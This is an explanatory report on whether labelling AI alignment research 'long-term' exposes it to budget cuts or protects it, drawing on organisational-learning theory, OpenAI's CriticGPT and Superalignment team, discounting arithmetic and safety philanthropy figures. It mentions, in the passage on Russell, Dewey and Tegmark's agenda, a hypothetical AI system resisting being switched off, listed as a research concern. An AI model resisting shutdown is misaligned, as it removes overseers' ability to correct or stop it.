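# How Labelling Research as Long-Term Affects Its Funding and Survival in AI Labs

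## What a long-term label is and what counts as survival

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ researchers to keep their systems from causing harm. Some of these researchers work on alignment, which means making AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, pursue what their developers and users intend. Filan (2021), introducing an interview with Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, described the aim as aligning future machine learning systems with human interests. Other researchers work on harms from systems already in use, including problems of fairness, privacy and transparency. Companies usually call this work responsible AI.

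In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace alignment research and research on present harms to different origins. Alignment began with philosophers' arguments about machines that surpass human intelligence. It later became a technical agenda that includes scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. Research on present harms draws instead on critical theory and the social study of technology. Alignment researchers tend to blame a failure on a badly specified objective, while researchers who study present harms tend to blame the institutions and data that carry old inequalities into new software.

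People inside and outside the companies often call alignment research "long-term" and responsible AI "near-term". Whether the "long-term" label reduces a team's funding or shortens its life depends on how a lab divides its resources. Managers decide how many posts a team may fill and how much compute it gets, meaning processor time used to train and run models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the newsletter writer taekim (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*) that the company had been short of compute for many years and that its most intense internal conversations were about who gets it. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI reassesses its regular compute budget every quarter, so a team's share can shrink without any announcement.

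Launch authority, a different sort of resource, is a team's say over whether and when a model reaches customers. If the company requires a team's approval before a release, that team can hold up revenue, unlike a team that only publishes papers.

### One project under two descriptions

A long-term label describes research as addressing distant or future risks. It may appear in a team's name, a job advertisement or a budget request. People often confuse the label with three other things. The real horizon is the time until people expect to need the research or to see it pay off. The content is the researchers' methods, data and experiments. The unit's place is where it belongs in the company, including whom it reports to and whether its work feeds into a product. Research labelled long-term can have a short horizon, and research in a product division can address problems that will matter most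 in ten years.

OpenAI's CriticGPT is a good example. Chatbot makers train their models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards answers that earn high ratings. The method fails when raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT to help them. It reads a question and an answer, mostly computer code, and writes a critique that quotes passages and points out their errors. So that they would know where the errors were, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to explain each one. Contractors then rated competing critiques without knowing their source, a second model learned to predict those ratings, and the critic was trained to write critiques with high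 predicted ratings. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

One can describe this project as preparation for superhuman AI. The researchers belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company had set up to find ways of controlling AI far more intelligent than people. They argued that models would soon reach a point where even experienced experts could not reliably judge their output. One can equally describe the project as quality control for a chatbot. In *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI began with catching errors in ChatGPT's code. It reported that people who used the critic outperformed people without it 60% of the time, and announced that it was starting to build such models into its own labelling work. It mentioned evaluating more advanced systems only after that.

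The work's actual horizon was short under either description, because the problem it addressed was already in the product. Almost all the data came from the process that trained ChatGPT, and the critic found hundreds of errors in training examples that raters had marked as flawless.

A successor was labelled as near-term work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding product. Maja Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT. "This work is not about preparing for a distant future," the team wrote, and pointed to defects the reviewer had already found in production. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI.

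The content of the work and the team setting changed along with the label. The Codex reviewer can search a whole codebase and run the code, and its developers accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues judged the earlier critic unsuitable for practical deployment. The work also moved from a separate research team to a collaboration with a product team. Any of these changes could explain a difference in how the two projects fared.

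Two descriptions of the reviewer provide a cleaner contrast, because the content, horizon and place were identical and only the emphasis differed. The talk in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), on a page dated one day before the written account, presented the reviewer as a case of scalable oversight, intended to keep people's ability to check code in step with the exponential growth of code written by AI. This contrast provides no evidence about funding, because OpenAI had already built and deployed the tool.

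### Where the near-term and long-term division came from

The division is older than the present AI companies. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that one subgroup considered popular fears about the eventual outcomes of AI, another considered shorter-term challenges such as privacy and malicious use, and a third considered ethics and law. The panellists were sceptical that machines would design ever more intelligent machines or that people would lose control of them on a large scale, though they wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave. The first subgroup also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".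 *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) later described one team on near-term concerns and another on "more speculative long-term outcomes", a division that put distance in time and doubt about the subject in a single category.

A widely supported research agenda then gave the two terms a formal place. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out examples of the work that an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures had called for, under the headings of short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term list includes economics and law, and four technical topics:

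- verification, or proving that a system meets its formal requirements;
- validity, or making sure that a system which meets them does nothing unwanted;
- security against manipulation;
- control by people once the system is running.

All four topics also appear in the long-term list. For the topic of control, the short-term example is the handover between an automated car and its driver, and the long-term example is a system that does not resist being switched off. Both lists include strong guarantees for machine learning methods. So from early on, the same kind of technical work could be labelled short-term or long-term, depending on which future system the researchers had in mind.

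By the end of the 2010s, writers were using "near-term" and "long-term" for rival groups of people as well as for topics. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reviewed these uses and found them inconsistent, sometimes within a single definition. One author had defined near-term issues by date, as those society is dealing with today, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions, each a matter of degree.

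| Dimension | Near-term end | Long-term end |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects much further in the future |
| Certainty | Problems that researchers understand fairly well | Uncertain or speculative problems |
| Extremity | Harms of any size | Harms on a very large scale |

Only capabilities and impacts concern time. Prunkl and Whittlestone think certainty and extremity are better understood as reasons people have for choosing a topic. The split between near-term and long-term also hides work that involves both. For example, today's algorithms might entrench inequality for generations, which would be a distant impact of a current capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone warned that researchers could neglect such questions because neither camp claims them. CriticGPT also involves both. It used current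 models, had an immediate use and dealt with errors that people could verify, but part of its justification concerned systems that no one had yet built.

A manager who cuts funding for a "long-term" team may be reacting to any of the four. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon, and the two disagreed more about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem now. A company could likewise dismiss a project as too distant when the real objection is that it looks intractable, and a new label would not answer that objection.

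Later critics added that the words are inaccurate and carry a judgment. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, point out that bias and discrimination will last for the foreseeable future, so "near term" is wrong for them, while failures to control AI might do serious harm within a decade or might have done so already. They add that "near term" can make people sound short-sighted and that "long term" can sound self-congratulatory. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, consider the split fuzzy and probably overstated, and warn that a perceived distinction can become self-fulfilling even when it rests on a misunderstanding. If so, an inaccurate label could still affect budgets, as long as the people who set them believe in it.

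Christiano has defended keeping a distinction between alignment and its near-term applications. He worried that companies would use alignment techniques to make their products extremely cautious and inoffensive, and that frustrated users would then turn against alignment itself. Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, accepted the worry but objected to any suggestion that the two kinds of work are separate. Making self-driving cars safe, for instance, requires methods for detecting and handling anomalies that researchers could reuse where the stakes are higher. The two positions are compatible, because Christiano was concerned with how the public understands the label "alignment", while Casper was discussing the content of the research and which methods carry over.

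### Closure, absorption and starvation

A research unit can fail to survive in three ways. The company can dissolve it (closure) or spread its staff across other teams (absorption), or the unit can keep its name but lose the resources it needs (starvation).

OpenAI's Superalignment team was starved of compute before it closed. When OpenAI announced the team, it committed 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received this allocation and got far less through the regular budget. The sources were anonymous and the exact amounts are not public, which is typical. Outsiders can usually date a closure from press reports or a company statement, but they learn of starvation only when someone talks. Counting only closures therefore overstates how many units survive.

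Absorption is the hardest of the three to judge because a unit's research may continue after the unit ends. Staff who move to a product team may carry on with the same experiments or spend their time on release deadlines. The lifespans of a unit and its line of research therefore need to be measured separately. For example, automated critique of code continued in the Codex reviewer after the team that had built CriticGPT ended.

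### The causal question

The question is whether, with content held fixed, a different label would have changed a unit's budget or lifespan. Let Y stand for either outcome and c for the unit's content. The effect of the label on that unit is then

Y(long-term label, c) − Y(product-tied label, c).

A product-tied label describes the work as improving or safeguarding a product now on sale. Nobody can observe the same unit under both a long-term label and a product-tied label at once, so the evidence has to come from comparing different units or from experiments that vary only the wording.

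Comparisons between units are risky because labels tend to go with particular topics and people. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analysed 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics. The two fields shared concerns about interpretability, benchmarks and governance, but 95.4% of the papers they could classify neither engaged much with the other field nor combined its concerns with their own. Some subjects belonged almost wholly to one field, such as self-improving AI in safety and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions in ethics. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties in their sample linked authors from the same camp. That figure probably overstates the separation, because they sorted papers by keyword, and about half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both camps. Both studies cover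 publications rather than company teams, but they give good reason to expect that a "long-term" team and a "near-term" team in the same lab will differ in much more than their names. If the long-term team closes sooner, the cause may be its topic, its staff or its distance from revenue.

A unit's position in the organization can be a cause of the label or a result of it. A team that already sits far from any product may call its work long-term because no product manager has asked for it, in which case its position explains both the label and a later funding cut. But executives may also put a team in a remote research division because its founders described the work as long-term, in which case the label led to the cut by changing the team's position. Comparing only units in similar positions removes the first problem but also hides the second effect. This report asks how the label affects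 research with the same content, and it counts changes in position caused by the label as part of that effect.

There are three main views on how a long-term label affects research. The first is that it exposes work to cuts, because organisations under pressure favour refining what they already do well (exploitation) over searching for new possibilities (exploration). The second is that it brings in money, recruits and protection that the same work would not get if it were labelled product improvement. The third is that a team's budget and lifespan depend on its bargaining power, meaning what it can withhold and who needs it, and that the label makes little difference.

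## The view that a long-term label makes research easy to cut

The view that a long-term label exposes research to cuts is based on a general account of how organisations learn. Managers repeat what has recently worked, and research on future AI systems produces results late, if at all. When managers need to free up money or compute, they look for work that nobody will miss this year, and they take the label "long-term" as a sign of such work. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, complained when he resigned in 2024 that safety had come second to products there. The underlying argument is much older and comes from research on business firms.

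### Why organisations favour near returns

The organisation theorist James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) pointed out that an organisation needs both exploration and exploitation, but that the two compete for the same money and staff. March argued that, compared with exploitation, the returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later, and appear further from the people whose work produced them. For example, an engineer who makes a chatbot faster can see the effect on usage within days, and so can the manager who sets the engineer's budget. A researcher who studies how to supervise superhuman systems may wait years for a proper test, and a different team may end up using the result.

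These differences compound. Success at a familiar task brings rewards, which encourage more practice and make the next success more likely. An organisation can become so skilled at an inferior activity that a better one it has barely tried looks like a poor choice. On this account, this can happen even if managers are neither greedy nor short-sighted, because they learn from experience and get clearer lessons sooner from exploitation.

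Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004) added detail to this account in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths* by modelling tasks that are rewarded only after a whole sequence of actions. Their simulated agents quickly learned the value of the steps just before the reward, but learned the value of earlier, preparatory steps only gradually. An organisation can give early steps more credit, but it then risks rewarding work that had nothing to do with the result.

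Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, identified a bias against new and risky options that look worse at first than they are. An organisation that drops such an option stops collecting evidence about it, so it never discovers the mistake. A lab that closes an alignment team after two disappointing years will not find out what the third year would have produced. Slower or less precise learning reduces this bias, but it also makes an organisation more likely to persist with bad projects.

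Formal models of learning usually assume that payoffs follow actions immediately, as Rahmandad (2008) noted in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, so experiments with real delays are a useful check. In one, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, 249 people ran a simulated service company. They chose pay levels and how to structure the work over 24 simulated quarters, and repeated the exercise four times. Investing in staff lowered profits at first but in the end was 50% more profitable than minimising labour costs. Participants whose decisions took longer to show results ended up closer to the cost-cutting strategy and earned less. The effect was statistically clear, but delay and the other variables together explained no more than 7% of the variation between participants.

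*Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020) found the same pull towards rapid returns among experienced managers. It also found that delay and uncertainty can make people stick with their initial strategy. This could protect long-term research at a lab whose leaders believed in it from the start.

### March's model of mutual learning

March illustrated the value of exploration with a simulation of how an organisation and its members learn from each other. The simulated world consists of m facts, each with a true value of 1 or −1. None of the n individuals observes these facts directly, and each starts with a random belief of 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) about every fact. The organisation also has a code, the beliefs built into its rules, procedures and customs, which starts with no opinion on any fact.

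In each period, individuals learn from the code. Where the code has an opinion that differs from an individual's, the individual switches to the code's opinion with probability p₁. In the same period the code moves towards the majority belief of those individuals who know more than it does. If that majority disagrees with the code about a fact, the probability that the code stays the same is

(1 − p₂)ᵏ,

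where k is the number of better-informed individuals who disagree with the code minus the number who agree with it. If p₂ is 0.5 and k is 3, for example, the code has a 12.5% chance of staying the same and an 87.5% chance of changing.

| Parameter | Meaning | Value in March's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of facts about the world | 30 |
| n | Number of individuals | 50 |
| p₁ | Rate at which individuals adopt the code (socialisation) | Varied from 0.1 to 0.9 |
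| p₂ | Rate at which the code adapts to better-informed individuals | Varied; 0.5 in the tests of turnover |
| p₃ | Chance per period that a newcomer replaces an individual | 0 in the basic version, then varied |
| p₄ | Chance per period that a fact changes | 0 in the basic version, 0.02 in the test of a changing world |

March ran each combination of settings 80 times. The individuals and the code converged on one shared set of beliefs, some of them false, and learning then stopped. Final knowledge was highest when individuals adopted the code slowly and the code adapted to individuals quickly. Adopting the code quickly helps individuals at first, because the code is usually more accurate than the average person. But the code can improve only by drawing on people who disagree with it, and fast adoption soon eliminates that disagreement.

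Other versions of the simulation support the same conclusion. A mix of fast and slow learners ended up knowing more than a group whose members all learned at the same average rate. Slow learners produced most of the improvement, but fast learners got most of the benefit, so individuals have little incentive to learn slowly. When facts changed over time and nobody left, the code's accuracy rose, then fell to the level of chance. Moderate turnover prevented this decline because newcomers brought different beliefs, even though they knew less on average than the people they replaced. A later extension of the model, *Exploration and exploitation revisited*, also found that a little turnover offsets the harm from fast socialisation.

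For AI labs, the model is most relevant to absorption. Researchers who doubt a lab's assumptions are useful to it as long as they keep doubting. If the lab spreads them across product teams, where they quickly take on the prevailing view, it loses a source of correction and may not notice. The model does not show that managers will cut such researchers. It has no budgets or delays, and, as *Cautious Exploitation* (Levinthal and Schliesmann, 2025) points out, the simulated organisation takes no action that could pay off. March's claim that exploration is vulnerable rests on his verbal argument about feedback, and the simulation shows what an organisation would lose if that argument is right. Few researchers have developed the simulation since. *Revisiting James March (1991)* (Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues, 2018) analysed 3,949 articles that cite March and found that most apply the terms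 "exploration" and "exploitation" to innovation and company performance.

Levinthal and Schliesmann also question whether favouring exploitation is a mistake. They simulated an organisation that repeatedly chooses among options with noisy payoffs, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. With ten options, it did best by always choosing the one it currently rated highest and revising its ratings slowly. Deliberate exploration helped only when every option showed its true value at the first try, so the difficulty was finding a good one. They contrast Google's search algorithm, where tests give fast and clear results, with its GoogleX division, where an early trial of driverless-car technology is a poor guide to the technology's eventual value. Alignment research is more like the driverless car, so on this analysis the main threat to it is a manager who reacts strongly to a few bad quarters.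 A lab that favours exploitation could still keep an alignment team for years if its leaders rated the team highly at the start and changed their minds slowly.

Competition can favour exploration too. March considered a contest in which each organisation's performance is a random draw, with some average and some variability, and only the best performer wins. Only a higher average helps against a single rival, but variability matters more as the number of rivals grows, because the winner is likely to be an organisation with an exceptionally good draw. AI companies do spend heavily on risky research into more capable systems, which counts against any claim that labs cut whatever is distant. March's reasoning supports the narrower claim that safety research to prevent disasters does little for a company's chance of finishing first, because it mainly removes very bad outcomes.

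### Three kinds of myopia

Levinthal and March's *The Myopia of Learning* (1993) described how organisations that learn from experience tend to overlook distant times, distant places and failures.

Organizations overlook the long term partly because it is hard to stockpile knowledge. "By the time knowledge is needed, it is too late to gain it," Levinthal and March wrote, and before then it is hard to say which knowledge will be useful. Extra money later may not help, because some capabilities take years to build however much a company spends. Decision makers who move on quickly also place little value on returns that will arrive after they have left.

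The benefits of exploration can also go to other organisations. A company that explores pays the whole cost and bears the whole risk, while its successful ideas spread to competitors. Each company therefore often does best to wait and copy, but if they all do, they explore too little. This applies to alignment research that a lab publishes, since a rival can use the method without having paid for the team. A new label would not solve this problem, which exists whether the research produces results next year or in ten years.

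Organisations overlook failures because practice makes failure rare. Levinthal and March give the example of nuclear safety, where engineers may go a whole career without a major accident and so overestimate their ability to prevent one. Senior managers also tend to underestimate risks, because people who get promoted have usually been lucky as well as able. An AI executive who has overseen a series of launches without a catastrophe may take that record as evidence that the company needs less safety research.

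Levinthal and March described a failure trap, in which a company abandons each new idea before it has had time to work and rushes to the next. They considered too much exploitation a more common problem, especially among successful organisations. They also reported that people take more risks when results are well above target, or below it but not so far below as to threaten survival. People whose results are only slightly above target tend to be cautious.

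### Why prevention earns little credit

Alignment research has another disadvantage because it is largely preventive. Repenning and Sterman (2001) examined why firms so often fail to sustain improvement programmes that work, using more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. Their title, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company.

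Repenning and Sterman treat a firm's capability, such as the reliability of its machines, as a stock that maintenance builds up and neglect runs down. A manager who needs more output can move staff from maintenance to production. Output rises at once, and the machines take time to deteriorate. They call this delay a "grace period". Breakdowns begin months or years later. Repairs then leave staff with even less time for maintenance, which causes more breakdowns.

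Managers can draw the wrong lesson from the grace period. Suppose they press each employee for six more hours of productive work a week. Employees find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and maintenance. The managers see only the six hours, so they think their pressure increased effort three times as much as it did. Firms also tend to promote people who rescue troubled projects over people who kept their projects out of trouble, and those promoted then favour others like themselves.

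A lab that moves researchers or compute from alignment to a product launch also sees the benefit before any harm. The product ships sooner, while any problems with a future system can't appear until the lab builds it.

Prevention can earn credit, however, and Repenning and Sterman describe two cases where it did. Relative to the value of its plants, the chemicals company Du Pont was spending 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran less of the time. Plants that adopted a planned maintenance programme cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by an average of 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, a similar programme raised maintenance costs by 30% in the first six months, but pump failures eventually fell from more than 640 a year to 131. After BP announced it would close the refinery, a company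 that noticed the improvement bought it.

Managers at both companies could count breakdowns and watch the number fall, but nobody can keep a similar count of disasters caused by AI systems that do not exist yet. The difficulty is more that such failures are rare than that they are far off, so a long-term team can partly overcome it by preventing some common failure along the way, as CriticGPT did when it found errors in ChatGPT's training data. Success can also put a programme at risk. A member of the Du Pont team predicted that managers would take people off the programme as soon as the problems subsided, and company-wide cost cuts later limited its expansion.

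### How a date can change a budget decision

A simple calculation shows how much can depend on a date. Suppose that a team costs 10, in millions of dollars, and that the lab discounts future gains at 20% a year. A gain of G that arrives in t years with probability p is then worth

pG / 1.2ᵗ

today. The lab can fund a product improvement that will certainly bring in 15 in a year, or a safety project with a 30% chance of a gain of 100.

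| Proposal | Expected gain | Stated date | Value today | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product improvement | 15 | 1 year | 12.5 | +2.5 |
| Safety project, described as long-term | 30 | 8 years | 7.0 | −3.0 |
| The same safety project, described as medium-term | 30 | 3 years | 17.4 | +7.4 |

Changing only the stated date moves the safety project from last place to first. The project ranks above the product improvement if managers expect its gain within about 4.8 years, and it covers its cost if they expect the gain within about 6 years.

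The result also depends on the discount rate and on how much of the gain goes to other companies. At a discount rate of 10%, the eight-year project would be worth 14.0 and the product improvement 13.6, so a patient lab would fund the safety project under either description. But if half of the gain went to other companies, even the three-year version would be worth only 8.7 and would not cover its cost.

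A lab can also lose research without anyone deciding to reject it. Suppose a project takes three years and the lab will need the results in eight. The project must start within five years, so managers can postpone it by three months at each of the next twenty quarterly reviews and still finish on time. Each delay frees money for something else and does no visible harm. At the twenty-first review, another delay would make the project late, but the choice looks the same as it did at the previous twenty. The consequences will not appear for another three years.

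Waiting can be sensible, because researchers may have better models to study later and some problems may turn out not to matter. But waiting is dangerous if the date is wrong. If the lab will need the results in five years rather than eight, only the first eight postponements are harmless, and managers who believe the eight-year date will postpone up to twelve more times, thinking that is harmless too.

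### From the real horizon to the label

March's argument is about when a project's returns actually arrive. If managers knew this for each project, they would favour projects with early returns, whatever their labels. The argument applies to the long-term label only if managers use the label to judge when returns will arrive.

An executive who reviews dozens of budget requests cannot read every team's papers and may have little besides the label to go on, and researchers who call their work long-term presumably have some reason to. Even a modest weight on the label can change the decision. Suppose that the safety project in the table will pay off in three years, and that a manager would estimate three years from the proposal alone and eight from the label alone. If the manager gives the label a weight of w, between 0 and 1, the estimated horizon is 3 + 5w years. The manager will choose the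 product improvement once that estimate passes 4.8 years, so a weight of just over 0.36 is enough to reverse the decision.

Managers may also take "long-term" to mean "speculative", a confusion Prunkl and Whittlestone described. If the label lowered a manager's estimate of the project's chance of success from 30% to 20%, the project would be worth 11.6 even with a three-year horizon, again less than the product improvement.

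Mistakes about timing can persist. In *Three essays on modeling dynamic organizational processes*, Rahmandad (2005) simulated four learning methods of differing sophistication on a simple task of dividing resources, and found that wrong beliefs about delays could seriously impair learning under all four. Rahmandad did not study where such beliefs come from, so the simulations do not show whether a label could cause them.

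There are good reasons to doubt that labels matter this much inside an AI lab. A research director who knows the field can judge a project from its experiments, and any manager can ask when the results will be ready. Managers also know that teams describe their work to suit the audience.

Even a label that misleads no one could do harm by changing where the work is done. Levinthal and March observed that fairly arbitrary divisions between departments become real over time, because people on each side hear less about the other side's work and come to see it as less relevant. If a lab puts a "long-term" team outside its product groups, product managers will hear less about the team's results, and perhaps no one will measure its effect on products. The team's returns then become more distant in March's organisational sense, even if they arrive no later.

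The label can also be an excuse for managers who want to close a team because of its cost, its results or a dispute with its leaders. In that case, long-term teams would close more often than others and executives would say the work was too long-term, but the teams would have closed under a different label too.

### What the view predicts

If a long-term label makes research easier to cut, several things should follow:

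- Managers who read the same proposal under two labels should give less to the long-term version. The gap should shrink when they also see a credible delivery date, because the label then adds little information.
- The gap should be widest among managers who know the work least, such as executives who have just taken over a division.
- Long-term teams should suffer delayed hiring and shrinking compute before they close, since postponement is easier than an open decision to stop.
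- Long-term teams should be most exposed at labs that are only just meeting their targets or are struggling to survive, and safest at labs that are far ahead of their targets.
- Relabelling a team as product-tied should increase its resources even if its research stays the same.

Some evidence that seems to support this view, such as research on drug trials and on finance chiefs outside AI, mainly concerns real delays in returns. It can support March's argument without showing that calling research long-term makes it easier to cut.

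Experiments would count strongly against the view if lab managers gave a project at least as many resources when it was labelled long-term as when it wasn't. The proposals would have to leave the delivery date unclear, because otherwise the managers would have no reason to rely on the label. Data on real teams could also refute the view, if teams with similar research and similar actual time horizons received the same resources and lasted equally long whatever they called their work.

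## The view that a long-term label brings money and protection

Some of the features that make long-term research easy to cut could also protect it. If everyone accepts that a team's results are years away, managers have little reason to close it for having none this quarter. A team that works on catastrophic risks may attract donors and recruits who would not support product work. Critics of AI companies also suspect that executives prefer research on distant risks because it casts no doubt on the products they sell today.

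In some of these arguments, the protection might come from housing the team in a separate unit or from an outside funder rather than from the label. A team could have either without calling its work long-term.

### Separate units under shared leadership

Management researchers have long advised companies to shield exploration from the targets of the main business. *The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) recommends structural ambidexterity, in which a company puts exploration and exploitation in separate units and links them only through senior management. The new unit has its own staff, processes and culture, so the habits of the established business can't overwhelm it. Its head sits on the same senior team as the heads of the older units, which gives the new unit access to the company's cash, talent and customers.

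O'Reilly and Tushman studied 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries. They counted a project as successful if it produced commercial results or the company put what it learned to practical use.

| Design | Where the project sat | Projects | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Inside the existing departments | 7 | A quarter |
| Cross-functional team | Inside the company, outside the management hierarchy | 9 | None |
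| Unsupported team | Outside both the company's organisation and its hierarchy | 4 | None |
| Ambidextrous | Separate unit, shared senior management | 15 | More than 90% |

Functional designs did as well as ambidextrous ones when the new product was a direct substitute for an old one. Among projects that changed design partway, seven of the eight that switched to the ambidextrous design improved substantially, and two of the three that abandoned it got substantially worse.

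USA Today was one of the companies that switched. In 1995 it set up an online news service on a separate floor with staff from outside the paper. The other executives saw the service as a competitor and shared little with it. The service made a small profit, but it ran short of cash and lost talented people. In 2000 the publisher replaced the service's head, kept the unit separate, and tied all executives' bonuses to growth across print, online and television. He also dismissed 40% of his executive team. The online service then did well, but with so many changes made at once, nobody can say how much the structure contributed.

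The comparison has other weaknesses as evidence about AI labs. The companies chose their own designs, so the ambidextrous projects may have had more committed leaders from the start. All 35 projects were also meant to make money eventually, whereas much alignment research is meant to prevent harm. And O'Reilly and Tushman measured whether projects succeeded, not whether they kept their budgets.

If the finding does carry over, success comes from the separate unit and its sponsors rather than from the label. All four unsupported teams failed, even though they were separate too. A lab that calls a team long-term but leaves it without an ally among senior executives is using the design that failed at USA Today.

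Ciba Vision, a contact lens maker, put its whole corporate research budget into six breakthrough projects. Its managers adopted the slogan "Healthy Eyes for Life", which O'Reilly and Tushman call largely rhetorical but important, because it linked the new projects with the conventional business. A long-term label has the opposite effect when product staff take it to mean that a team's work has nothing to do with theirs.

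### Why exploration needs tolerance for failure

Labelling a team's research as long-term could still help if it led managers to judge the team later. Suppose an alignment team has a 20% chance each quarter of producing something an executive would notice. If the lab closes any team that has nothing to show after a year, this one closes with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the first review comes after three years instead, the probability for the same research falls to 0.8¹², or 7%.

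The economist Gustavo Manso worked out how an employer should reward people for this kind of work. In the model in Manso (2011), *Motivating Innovation*, a worker makes two attempts at a task. A familiar method succeeds with known probability p₁. A new method has an unknown probability of success, which the worker expects to be lower, at q. If the new method succeeds once, the worker revises the estimate upwards to q′, which is higher than p₁. If it fails, the worker goes back to the familiar method. Ignoring the cost of effort, trying the new method first is worthwhile when

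q ≥ p₁ − p₁(q′ − p₁) / (1 + q′ − p₁).

With p₁ at 0.5 and q′ at 0.7, for example, the new method is worth trying if its initial chance of success is at least about 42%. This threshold is below 50% because trying the method also provides information.

The employer cannot see which method the worker uses or whether the worker is making any effort, and can only pay according to results. Manso derived the cheapest contract that makes exploration the worker's best choice.

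| First attempt | Second attempt | Pay under the best contract for exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | A large reward |
| Success | Failure | Nothing |
| Failure | Success | A reward, sometimes with extra pay for the early failure |
| Failure | Failure | Nothing, or sometimes pay for the early failure |

Researchers earn nothing for an early success alone, because the familiar method is the most likely way to get one. In an alignment team, the familiar method might be writing another paper on a standard benchmark. Researchers can deserve payment for an early failure when the new method is so risky that failing is better evidence of exploration than succeeding twice.

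This contract works only if the employer can commit to it. Manso showed that a series of short-term contracts cannot reproduce it, and that when the new method is demanding enough for the worker, no such series will get the worker to try it. If the employer rewards success in the first period, the worker uses the familiar method, and if it rewards failure, the worker does nothing. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also encourages safe choices. So the model supports job security more strongly for researchers who would otherwise choose safe work than for those who would otherwise do little.

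In a lab, a promise about budgets and review dates takes the place of the contract, and a label is at most a sign of such a promise. A lab can break even an explicit promise, as OpenAI reportedly did with its Superalignment team. Manso also cites evidence that managers in conglomerates are more reluctant to invest in novel projects because headquarters might reallocate their resources. Researchers who expect the same of their lab will probably choose safer projects, even if their team is labelled long-term.

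In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested the effects of patient funding by comparing the careers of two groups of scientists. The first were biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which tolerates early failure and lets its investigators change direction. The second were similarly accomplished scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose grants have shorter review cycles and deliverables defined in advance. Because HHMI appoints people who are already exceptional, the researchers weighted the NIH group to resemble them and looked at how each group's output changed over time. HHMI investigators published high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into new topics more often.

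Some of the gap may still reflect HHMI's skill at spotting people about to do their best work. HHMI support also differs from an NIH grant in several ways, so the study can't separate the effect of tolerating failure from the effects of freedom or prestige. But the label is unlikely to explain the gap. Both groups did basic research that anyone could have called long-term, but their funding came on different terms.

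### Grants, recruits and public standing

Researchers on advanced AI can get money from philanthropy, which most product teams cannot, and this funding is growing quickly. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main backers are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

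The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives rough estimates for the field. These are its five largest donors:

| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

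Including smaller donors, the estimates add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The true totals are somewhat lower because some donors give through others on the list. The amount for alignment is lower still, since "AI safety" here also covers policy, training programmes and, at the OpenAI Foundation, AI's effects on young people.

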